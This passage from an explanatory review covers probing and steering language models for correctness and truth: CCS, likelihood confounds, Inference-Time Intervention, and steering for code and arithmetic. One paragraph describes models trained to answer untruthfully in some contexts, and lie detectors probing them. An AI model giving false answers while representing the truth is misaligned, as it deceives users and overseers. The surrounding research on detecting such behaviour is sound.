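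Fitting the direction on cleaner pairs, each a correct program and a version of it with one bug, made it worse at choosing among independent programs. It separated new BigCodeBench pairs of this kind with 83.3 percent accuracy, but it picked the right program from BigCodeBench's original candidates only 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for directions fitted on the original, messier pairs. Part of the loss came from the choice of layer, since the layer that best detects a small bug isn't the best one for comparing independent programs. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raised accuracy to 32.9 percent. On HumanEval the loss was much smaller, from 52.8 to 47.6 percent.

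Surface changes don't seem to be responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues had another language model rewrite the buggy programs, for instance by renaming variables, without changing how they failed. Adding these versions to the training pairs changed the BigCodeBench score only from 19.6 to 19.0 percent. The direction fails when the kind of wrong program changes from a damaged copy of the right solution to an independent attempt with its own errors. Some of the 56.7 percent may also have come from recognising the style of the reference solutions, a cue that the single-bug pairs largely remove. A programmer who wants to rank a model's attempts would therefore do better to fit the direction on real failed attempts at similar tasks than on correct code with bugs added.

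## Is the direction correctness, or something that accompanies it?

These directions at least partly capture something that accompanies correctness. A model's right answers are usually the ones it was most likely to give, and experiments on question answering suggest that probes trained to predict correctness rely heavily on that likelihood. Likelihood explains less of probes' success on statements that a model only reads, because some truth probes work even where true statements are less likely than false ones.

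Suppose a model prefers the right capital for 90 of 100 countries. For the other 10 it prefers a famous wrong city, such as Istanbul instead of Ankara for Turkey. A probe that measures only likelihood picks the right capital 90 times. So does a probe that measures correctness but makes random errors a tenth of the time:

| Probe | 90 countries where the right capital is likelier | 10 countries where a wrong city is likelier | Overall accuracy |
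|---|---|---|---|
| Measures likelihood | 90 right | 0 right | 90 percent |
| Measures correctness, with errors | 81 right | 9 right | 90 percent |

Testing on more countries in the same proportions wouldn't distinguish the two probes. Only answers that are correct but unlikely, or incorrect but likely, can do that, and there are few of these when the model is accurate.

### Looking for truth without labels

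The risk of finding the wrong feature is greatest when a researcher has no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels because people can't reliably label answers to questions that are too hard for them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

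CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records a hidden state for each. These differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" hidden state, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

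L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one probability is near zero. Without it, a probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0 and 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

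Averaged over five models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic labels and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after a correction for their bias toward one of the two labels. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

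They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the result may show only that an unusual prompt confused the model, not that the probe found the truth while the model said something false.

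One comparison suggested that the logic of negation contributed little to accuracy. Subtracting the "No" hidden state from the "Yes" one for each question and taking the first principal component of these differences gave the right answer 70.1 percent of the time, without using consistency at all.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and its confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, although its answers depend only on whether the question has that property.

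A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. One can make any probe give any other set of yes-or-no answers by subtracting each of the two probabilities from 1 wherever an answer needs to change. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1, so the consistency term stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues correct the original loss so that its confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, and with this correction the confidence term also stays the same.

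These theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute such answers. If a hidden state were just a sum of features, a property of the question would shift the "Yes" and "No" hidden states equally. A linear probe would then raise or lower p⁺ and p⁻ together, but CCS requires them to move in opposite directions. So a linear probe can use the property only if the hidden states also combine it with the answer word, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

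Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on three models, the largest being DeepMind's Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters. They took prompts that label a film review as positive or negative and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS and two other unsupervised methods then classified the reviews with 50 percent accuracy, no better than chance. The two other methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many runs of CCS did too, some with 100 percent accuracy, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

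A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The probe may not represent her beliefs, though. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could be detecting whether her word matches the answer word, the kind of combination a linear probe needs.

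In another experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text. The prompt asked for the text's topic and included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, avoided answering "company" even when that was correct. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Probes in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions were also less affected by Alice's views. When she stated her opinion explicitly, she had to repeat it several times before these probes predicted it.

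Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy only on training data. If it also works well on new data, the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews, and the unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature instead.

Burns had already suggested a reply to this kind of objection in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, few features in a model behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. They disagree because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and all of those beliefs can be consistent under negation.

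### Why CCS finds whatever stands out

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS so often finds the most prominent feature. They trained probes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with each term of the loss separately, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81 and 100 percent with only the confidence term, and between 60 and 70 percent with only the consistency term, which is meant to capture the logic of truth.

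The confidence term in the CCS loss favors probes that give large positive or negative scores. A probe with a weight vector of fixed length gets such scores by pointing along directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, so the term pushes CCS toward the top principal components. This helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

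Schouten and Bloem's remedy is to measure consistency relative to variation. They look for a direction along which the sum of a pair's two hidden states is small compared with how much individual hidden states vary. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights, and the accuracy is similar to that of CCS. But the method still needs pairs that differ in only one feature, and it cannot distinguish truth from another feature that reverses between the two texts.

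*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes CCS as assuming that, once normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature should be knowledge. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested that assumption on less artificial data. One dataset contains political claims that a probe could sort by truth or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even though the prompt was clearly about truth. Most methods also sorted a set of online comments by toxicity when the prompt was about something else. Combining several principal components fixed the first problem but not the second, and no method they tried was reliable overall. They also note that someone without labels might not notice such failures.

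### Answer basins

Labels can rule out a feature unrelated to correctness, such as "Banana", but not likelihood, which usually goes with correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many directions named after correctness, safety or social bias really reflect how likely the model is to give each answer.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so they group all the continuations that give an answer a to a question q into its answer basin. The basin's mass is their total probability:

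m(a) = Σ P(y | q), summed over all continuations y that give answer a

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.2, and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.1. If these are its only ways of giving that answer, the basin of Paris has a mass of 0.8. An answer can therefore have a large mass even if every wording of it is improbable.

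The hypothesis has two parts. After an answer, the hidden state's position along one direction should increase with the answer's mass compared with other answers to the same question. Before the answer, its position along another direction should increase with how concentrated the masses are:

C = Σ m(a)², summed over all answers

C is the probability that two independently sampled answers agree. For three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, C is 0.66. If the three are equally likely, C is about 0.33.

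Yu and colleagues tested this on the 7 and 14 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models and the 4 and 12 billion parameter Gemma 3 models. They used ARC-Challenge science questions for correctness, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety, and also ran experiments on the word problems in GSM8K. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated the masses from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options. For word problems, they sampled many solutions and counted how often each final answer appeared.

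Before the model answered, a linear probe correctly identified which of two new questions had the higher concentration 75 to 78 percent of the time on GSM8K and 63 to 74 percent on the other two question sets, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found, which predicts from a trivia question alone whether the model will get it right, may instead measure how far the model has settled on one answer.

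### Training on questions the model gets wrong

To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained one set on aligned pairs, which came from questions where the right answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and the other on conflicting pairs, where the wrong answer had much more. They then used each probe to choose answers to the same new questions.

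The baseline picks the answer with the highest average log probability per token. In all twelve combinations of four models and three tasks, aligned training beat it and conflicting training fell below it. A direction that measured correctness alone should have been about the same in both cases. But falling below the baseline is a weaker result than a full reversal. On ARC-Challenge, the baseline was right 50 to 65 percent of the time and guessing would be right 25 percent, so a probe could fall below the baseline and still prefer right answers.

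The effect was smaller when a model wrote out its reasoning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, the aligned probe chose a correct solution for 78.7 percent of 188 new problems and the conflicting probe for 70.7 percent. The conflicting probe could have reached that figure without detecting correctness. It chose among 128 solutions sampled from the model, and if most of those were correct, a random choice would usually have been correct too.

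Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs in which both answers were wrong, with the answer of larger mass as the positive example. These probes never saw a right answer in training. Here is how often they chose the right answer on ARC-Challenge, in percent:

| Model | Average log probability | Probe trained only on wrong answers | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
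| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

The wrong-only probes also beat the baseline by 5 to 15 points on SafetyBench. The first row casts doubt on whether Armstrong and colleagues' direction represents correctness. That direction raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 48 to 80 percent in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Yu and colleagues' setup differs in several ways, but their probe reached nearly the same accuracy without any examples of correctness. So most of Armstrong and colleagues' gain could have come from tracking the model's own preference among answers.

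This doesn't prove that the direction represents only probability, because the more probable of two wrong answers may also be closer to correct. If the question is which planet is largest, for instance, a model will probably give "Saturn" a higher probability than "Mercury", and Saturn is also closer to the truth. A direction that represents how plausible an answer is could rank both the wrong answers and the right one.

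### A vector that favours the likelier answer

Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on mass when they steered the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. They computed a vector by averaging the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers on questions where the right answer had more mass. They then added this vector, scaled by at most a tenth, to the hidden states while the model scored the answers to other questions from BBQ and SafetyBench.

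When Yu and colleagues steered a model with a vector built to favour correct answers, the answer that was already more likely gained more log probability than the other, whether it was right or wrong. The vector could therefore strengthen the model's existing mistakes. They tested only one model and measured changes in answer scores, so we can't tell from this experiment how often steering would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

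The vector could also have made the model more decisive in general. Suppose steering multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1.5. An answer that starts at 60 percent then rises to about 65 percent whether or not it is right. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length would help show whether the effect is specific to this direction.

The questions used to build a vector also affect its direction. In plots of their top two principal components, vectors from aligned and conflicting questions pointed in nearly opposite directions, even though both were averages of right minus wrong. Larger mass gaps also gave longer vectors, and the extra length explained much of their greater steering strength. Two studies may therefore report different effects for a "correctness vector" partly because their models differed in how well they could already answer the questions used to build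 it.

### Likelihood, or what the model takes to be true?

When a model assigns more probability to a wrong answer than to the right one, it has usually never learned the fact or learned it wrongly. A direction that encodes what the model represents as true would then also favour the wrong answer. The experiments with conflicting pairs therefore count against the idea that these probes measure correctness as the answer key defines it, but they don't show whether the probes measure what the model is likely to say or what it represents as true.

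When a probe is right more often than the model, the model may have knowledge it isn't expressing, or its outputs may be biased. A talk about *Cognitive Dissonance*, a paper on disagreements between probes and outputs, describes a typical case in which a model's answers are 70 percent accurate and a probe reaches 75 percent. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, simply correcting the models' bias toward one label raised their accuracy by 4.4 points. To show that a probe detects correctness beyond mass, one would have to compare its accuracy with that of picking the answer with the largest basin mass. The average log probability per token is a weaker baseline because it depends on how an answer is worded.

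The hypothesis does not directly apply to statements that the model only reads. "Paris is in France" doesn't answer a question, so it has no basin until someone supplies a question. If the question is "Which country is Paris in?", the relevant mass is that of the country the statement names. That mass can't explain the best truth probes, because they also work on negated statements. "Paris is not in Japan" is true even though Japan has a small mass as an answer. Marks and Tegmark's control for likely text failed on negated statements.

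The other option is to ask the model "Is this statement true?" and measure the probability it gives to "yes". Existing controls can't rule out that a truth direction tracks this probability. Marks and Tegmark's models had almost certainly learned the facts, so their answers should nearly always have matched the truth. Wording-only baselines don't help either, because they test for cues in the text and not for the model's judgement. For simple statements, then, a truth direction clearly represents more than the likelihood of the text, but it could still represent the answer the model would give if asked.

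Separating these possibilities requires a model that gives a false answer while still representing the right one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. Probes trained on truthful contexts still tended to track the truth in the untruthful ones, where the most likely output was false. The evidence from role-play is mixed. Bürger and colleagues' detector detected most of a model's lies, but Lampinen and colleagues' direction reversed when the model's answers did. Repeating the answer-basin experiments on models trained to answer untruthfully would show whether a correctness probe follows the answer a model has learned to give or the one it would otherwise have given.

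## Does pushing along a correctness direction produce more correct answers?

Pushing along a correctness direction sometimes produces more correct answers, mostly when it changes how the model approaches the question. Steering can raise a model's score by making it avoid popular misconceptions, or by making it write out its working when the prompt asks only for the answer. Results conflict on whether steering produces more correct computer programs. No vector gave a consistent gain in the most thorough search so far for a direction that improves reasoning itself.

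### Steering toward the truth

Much of this work builds on *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to separate true from false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Their best probe on LLaMA-7B was right 83.3 percent of the time, and they report a gap of 40 points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own output. They took this as a sign that the model contains information about what is true that its answers don't reflect. The two accuracies are hard to compare, though, because a probe can be right about half the time by guessing between true and false, while a model that has to write its own answer has no comparable chance of guessing correctly.

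Instead of changing the whole hidden state, they steered attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained one probe per head, found that many heads did no better than chance, and kept the 48 with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads they computed a difference-in-means direction θ of length one and the standard deviation σ of the head's output along it. While the model was generating, they replaced the head's output a with

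a′ = a + ασθ

at every token. They set α to 15 after trying a range of values, so the push is 15 times the usual spread along the direction. Since α, σ and θ are all fixed, the edit adds the same vector whatever the question is, and one can write it permanently into the model's weights.

TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. All figures are percentages:

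| Model | True × informative, unsteered | True × informative, steered | True, unsteered | True, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 31.6 | 49.1 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.7 | 66.6 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 88.6 |

Dividing one score by the other shows that the gain came with a drop in the informative share of Vicuna's answers, from about 93 to 84 percent. As the steering got stronger, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

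The size of the improvement depended on the direction. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, with each vector at its best strength, random directions raised the combined score only from 30.5 to 31.2, the probes' own weight vectors raised it to 34.8, and the differences in means raised it to 42.3. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead of steering raised it to 49.5.

Part of the gain probably came from a more cautious way of answering. When the models only had to rank the answers supplied with each question, steering raised accuracy by 0.2 points for LLaMA-7B and by 4 to 6 points for Alpaca and Vicuna, much less than it raised the share of true answers they wrote. The same vectors, without refitting, also raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on Google search queries from 46.6 to 51.3 percent, on TriviaQA from 89.6 to 91.1, and on MMLU from 35.7 to 40.2. These gains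 are small, but they are better evidence that the direction is related to correctness in general, because those questions were not designed around misconceptions.

A later experiment in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen2-7B. On 617 held-out questions, the model scored 9.1 points higher when pushed toward correctness than when pushed away from it by the same amount, while a random direction made a difference of −0.8 points. Some of that 9.1-point gap may come from the push away lowering the score rather than the push toward raising it.

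### Repairing programs and breaking them

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports the clearest success with code. It extracts a correctness direction from two Qwen2.5-Coder models and tests it on the programming problems in MBPP+. Adding the direction raised pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt, by up to 15.6 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9 and 11.7 percent, respectively. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports that steering attention heads improved functional correctness and reduced security flaws.

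A change in pass@1 is a net figure, so it can hide many programs that the vector broke. A vector that repairs 20 programs and breaks 10 raises pass@1 by the same amount as one that repairs 10 and breaks none.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts repairs and breakages separately. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many candidate features, each with its own direction. Steering along the feature for correct code repaired 4.04 percent of the programs that had failed but broke 14.66 percent of those that had worked. For a model that solves a share p of the problems, applying the vector to every problem therefore changes that share by

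0.0404(1 − p) − 0.1466p

Applying the vector would increase the number of correct answers only when p, the share of problems the model already solves, is below about 0.22. A model that solves half would lose about 5 points. The vector could be applied only where a probe predicts failure, but the probe would have to correctly classify most of the working programs.

Experiments that steer a model toward incorrect answers also need careful controls. To steer toward incorrect code, the same experiment used a coefficient of 287, about ten times the 29 used to steer toward correct code. At 287, even steering with a control feature unrelated to correctness ruined the output.

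Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found no gain from steering diffusion language models. These models start from a row of blanks, then fill in and revise many positions over several steps. One might have expected steering to work well in them, because a sign that the program is wrong could appear while there is still time to change it.

Difference-in-means probes detected a signal of correctness in six models, ranking passing above failing attempts at the same problem with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81. In one of the models, DiffuCoder, the probes could still partly separate programs that differed only by a small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=" (0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of such edits), so they weren't just recognising style. However, the probes had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence.

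Steering DiffuCoder along the probe's direction gave these results:

| Intervention | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3 |
| Ten random directions, average | 42.9 |
| Toward passing programs | 38.8 |
| Toward failing programs | 29.8 |

In a second experiment, the unsteered model solved 15 of 30 problems. It solved 14 when steered toward passing programs and 5 when steered toward failing ones. Steering only the positions that were still blank left the score at 15. Thirty problems are too few to exclude a modest gain, since a rise of 10 percentage points would be three more solved problems. But the larger loss in the failing direction appeared in both experiments, so the vector did affect the programs without fixing them.

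### Steering a search through arithmetic

When steering fails, the reason can always be that the researchers missed the right vector, layer or moment. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this doubt by studying a model small enough to search thoroughly. It has 3 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on a single puzzle, so it can't have seen the test problems elsewhere.

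The puzzle, ChainSearch, comes from the numbers round of the television show *Countdown*. The player must combine some of six given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number at most once and producing only positive whole numbers. The model writes out every move and the numbers that remain, and can write BACK to undo a move. In one example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The solution starts with 6 × 75 = 450, then BACK, then 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. It ends with the full expression, which counts as the answer.

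Nwadike and colleagues used two labels for correctness. Final-answer correctness is whether the finished expression equals the target. Reachability is whether the model could still get to the target from the current numbers without backtracking. For example, it can't reach a target of 425 if only 4 and 10 are left.

The paper's example of reachability contains a mistake. It describes 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end, but the remaining numbers can still reach the target of 425: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If the reachability labels in the experiments contain similar errors, those results are noisier than they look. The problem wouldn't affect the final-answer labels, which only require evaluating an expression.

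Linear probes predicted final-answer correctness better than chance from early in the solution, and the AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Much of that rise may come from probes detecting that the search succeeded, since the model has written out most of it by then. The early signal is more relevant to steering because later steps can still change.

They then built vectors in three ways:

- from the weights of a linear probe;
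- from the difference in means;
- by direct optimisation, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a vector v to make a valid final answer as likely as possible when added to the hidden state.

Direct optimisation gives steering its best chance, because it doesn't require v to be useful for reading correctness. It looks for whatever vector helps.

None of the three consistently improved the model's answers. These are results from steering attention heads, where the directions had been most stable, on 256 test problems:

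| Vector | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering produced at most five repairs in any setting in this comparison. Nwadike and colleagues also varied the layer component, the token position, the number of heads, the strength and the sign. In a test on 512 problems, steering repeatedly during a solution changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors were strong enough to affect the output, since they changed the length of the solutions, how often the model backtracked and whether its final expression was well formed.

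A net gain of two on 256 problems is less than one percentage point, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. It also tested only one tiny model, trained on a single task. A large model has learned many ways of answering from its training text, and a vector might make it switch to a better one. The ChainSearch model always writes out its search, so it has no better method to switch to.

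Direct optimisation also gave poor results in DiffuCoder. When Miglani and colleagues trained a vector to raise the probability of reference solutions, the model solved 5 of the 30 problems instead of 15, and 9 of its programs compiled instead of 26. Both studies trained a vector to make a given correct text more likely, then tested it on text the model wrote itself. A vector can make the given text more likely without improving what the model writes.

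### Getting a model to show its working

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) obtained much larger gains on mathematics from an ordinary difference in means. They asked models to answer problems without an explanation and marked each answer right or wrong. For every attention head, they then took the difference between its average output at the last token of the prompt on problems the model got right and on problems it got wrong.

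Their main change from Inference-Time Intervention was in the choice of heads. Many heads carry information about correctness without having much influence on what the model writes next, so Dutta and colleagues looked for heads that would change the first word of the answer. They counted how often each token came first in right answers (p₊) and in wrong ones (p₋), and scored each head by

s = (p₊ − p₋) · W_U W_O σθ

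Here σθ is one standard deviation along the head's correctness direction, W_O carries the head's output into the hidden state, and W_U turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. A head scores high if pushing it along that direction favours tokens that tend to begin correct answers. The steered heads were the eight highest-scoring ones from the last layer or last few layers.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The ITI columns show results for Inference-Time Intervention refitted to the same problems. MATH-500 is a set of harder, competition-style questions.

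| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, COMPASS | GSM8K, ITI | MATH-500, unsteered | MATH-500, COMPASS | MATH-500, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.2 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 55.2 | 77.8 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4 | 88.0 | 22.3 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 30.3 |

On GSM8K, the steered Llama model matched the 83.4 percent it scored when prompted to reason step by step, and the other two models came fairly close to their prompted scores of 92.3 and 96.1 percent. The vectors also worked on new problems without refitting. For example, the Qwen model's score rose from 65.6 to 80.4 percent on altered versions of GSM8K problems.

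The first words of the answers suggest that steering works by getting the model to work through a problem before stating a result. Right answers tended to begin with "To", which usually leads into the working, and wrong ones with "$", which is often followed at once by a result. When asked how much milk Mary gets from 30 sheep if half of them give 1 kilogram each and half give 2, the unsteered Llama answered "15 kg". The steered model began "To find the total milk collected", worked out both halves and got the right answer, 45 kg.

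So the vector seems to have captured whether the model was about to show its working, even though the labels marked correctness. Steered answers were longer, averaging 143 tokens instead of 93 for Llama on GSM8K. When Dutta and colleagues reversed the vector, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 46.8 percent, well below its unsteered score. This fits the same explanation if the reversed vector suppressed working that the model would otherwise have written. Making the model begin with "To" without changing its hidden states would show how much of the gain comes from that one word.

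The controls support the choice of both vector and heads, although the effect is small. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0 percent with steering and 40.8 percent without it, compared with 41.1 percent when Dutta and colleagues steered random heads from the same layer and 39.7 percent when they used random directions. The paper's main results list an unsteered score of 42.4 percent, which would reduce the gain from 4.2 points to less than 3. The effect on GSM8K is far larger, and steering a single head produced more than half of it.

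### A separate direction for each question

The largest gains come from giving every question its own vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran each question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking only for the answer. They replaced the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt with the hidden state at one token of the reasoning, then let the model continue. They called the copied state recovering if the model then gave the right answer, and failed if it didn't. They did this for every token of the reasoning, up to 400 per question. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 percent of the states were recovering.

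For each question they averaged the recovering states into c⁺ and the failed states into c⁻, and built the direction

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model started its answer, they rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, without changing its length. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 25 tasks, which range from arithmetic to recommending films:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
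|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no steering | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Toward the question's c⁺ | 80 | 82 |
| Toward the question's d | 85 | 86 |
| Toward the question's c⁻ | 9 | 16 |
| Toward the average d for the task | 46 | 50 |

The steered models beat their own step-by-step reasoning with about 19 tokens per answer, a tenth as many as the reasoning took.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the labels used to build these directions depend on the right answer. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and the copied states contain no useful reasoning and just make the model answer "yes" or "no" at random. The recovering states would then be the ones that made it answer "yes". Their average would push the model toward "yes", and the method would score 100 percent even if the model contained no knowledge of the answer.

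Something like this may have happened on the tasks with few possible answers. On true-or-false logic expressions, the steered Llama was right 100 percent of the time and wrote about 3 tokens per answer. When steered toward c⁻, it was right 7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, so it must usually have given the opposite answer or no readable answer.

Chance is less likely to explain the results in arithmetic, where few states would produce the right number by accident. On GSM8K, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 9 to 86 percent, and the model wrote short calculations averaging 39 tokens. Here the vector seems to start a useful computation, although the researchers still needed the answer key to find the vector.

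A direction shared across questions would avoid this problem, since one could build it from solved questions and use it on new ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions within each task and tested the average on the same questions it came from, which should favour it. Overall accuracy didn't improve. In both models, accuracy rose by more than 10 points on only two tasks, GSM8K and multistep arithmetic. In Llama, it rose from 9 to 32 percent on GSM8K and from near 0 to 48 percent on multistep arithmetic. Step-by-step reasoning also helped most on these tasks, so the direction their questions share may again be an instruction to start calculating.

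Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the answer-only prompt, without the reasoning or the answer. Steering with the predicted directions didn't change accuracy. They suggest training language models to align their hidden states with the directions they collected, but haven't tried this.

### Why reading and steering come apart

Programs can fail for many different reasons, which Miglani and colleagues offer as one explanation for their negative result. One program needs a different boundary condition, another a missing update, and a third a new algorithm. All three get the label "fail", but no single edit would fix them all. One can write the change that would repair attempt i as

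dᵢ = g + sᵢ

where g is common to all repairs and sᵢ is specific to this one. If the specific parts point in many different directions, averaging over attempts cancels them and leaves g. A probe needs only g, because all it has to do is separate right from wrong. But if g just marks an attempt as right or wrong, adding it changes the mark and leaves the mistake in place.

The results for per-question directions fit this account. Within a task, a linear probe could distinguish recovering states from failed ones on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama, so recovering states share something a probe can detect. But on most tasks, steering along the average direction didn't help, while steering along each question's own direction did.

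When there is a single behaviour to switch on, a constant push can be enough. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering as a change in how strongly a model expects a concept to apply, before it considers the evidence in the prompt. If P is the probability that the model behaves according to the concept, their account implies

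log[P / (1 − P)] after steering = log[P / (1 − P)] before steering + km

where m is the steering strength and k doesn't depend on the text. They tested the account mainly on personas, such as answering questions as a narcissist would. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities on data they had held out.

Suppose the same rule applied to the choice between a true answer and a popular misconception, and that steering added 2 to the log-odds of the true answer. If that answer started with a probability of 27 percent, it would rise to 73 percent, so the model would usually give it. If the model had barely learned the fact and gave the true answer a probability of 0.25 percent, steering would raise it to only 1.8 percent. Steering would therefore help mainly when the true answer was already fairly likely. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test correctness, however.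 Yu and colleagues' vector strengthened whichever answer was already likelier, so steering can also make a false answer more likely.

The vector that best measures a property may also be the wrong one for steering, as Park and colleagues' distinction between measuring and steering directions suggests. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's Llama probes, the weight vector had a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 with a vector nearly identical to the difference in means. This difference between the vectors may explain why Li and colleagues got better results steering with differences in means than with probe weights. It can't explain the failures in ChainSearch and DiffuCoder, because the researchers there also steered with differences in means.

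A model may also make little use of the signal that a probe reads. When Miglani and colleagues added random noise to DiffuCoder's hidden states, the probe became less accurate, but the model's programs passed their tests about as often as before. Later layers might also undo an edit before it reaches the output.

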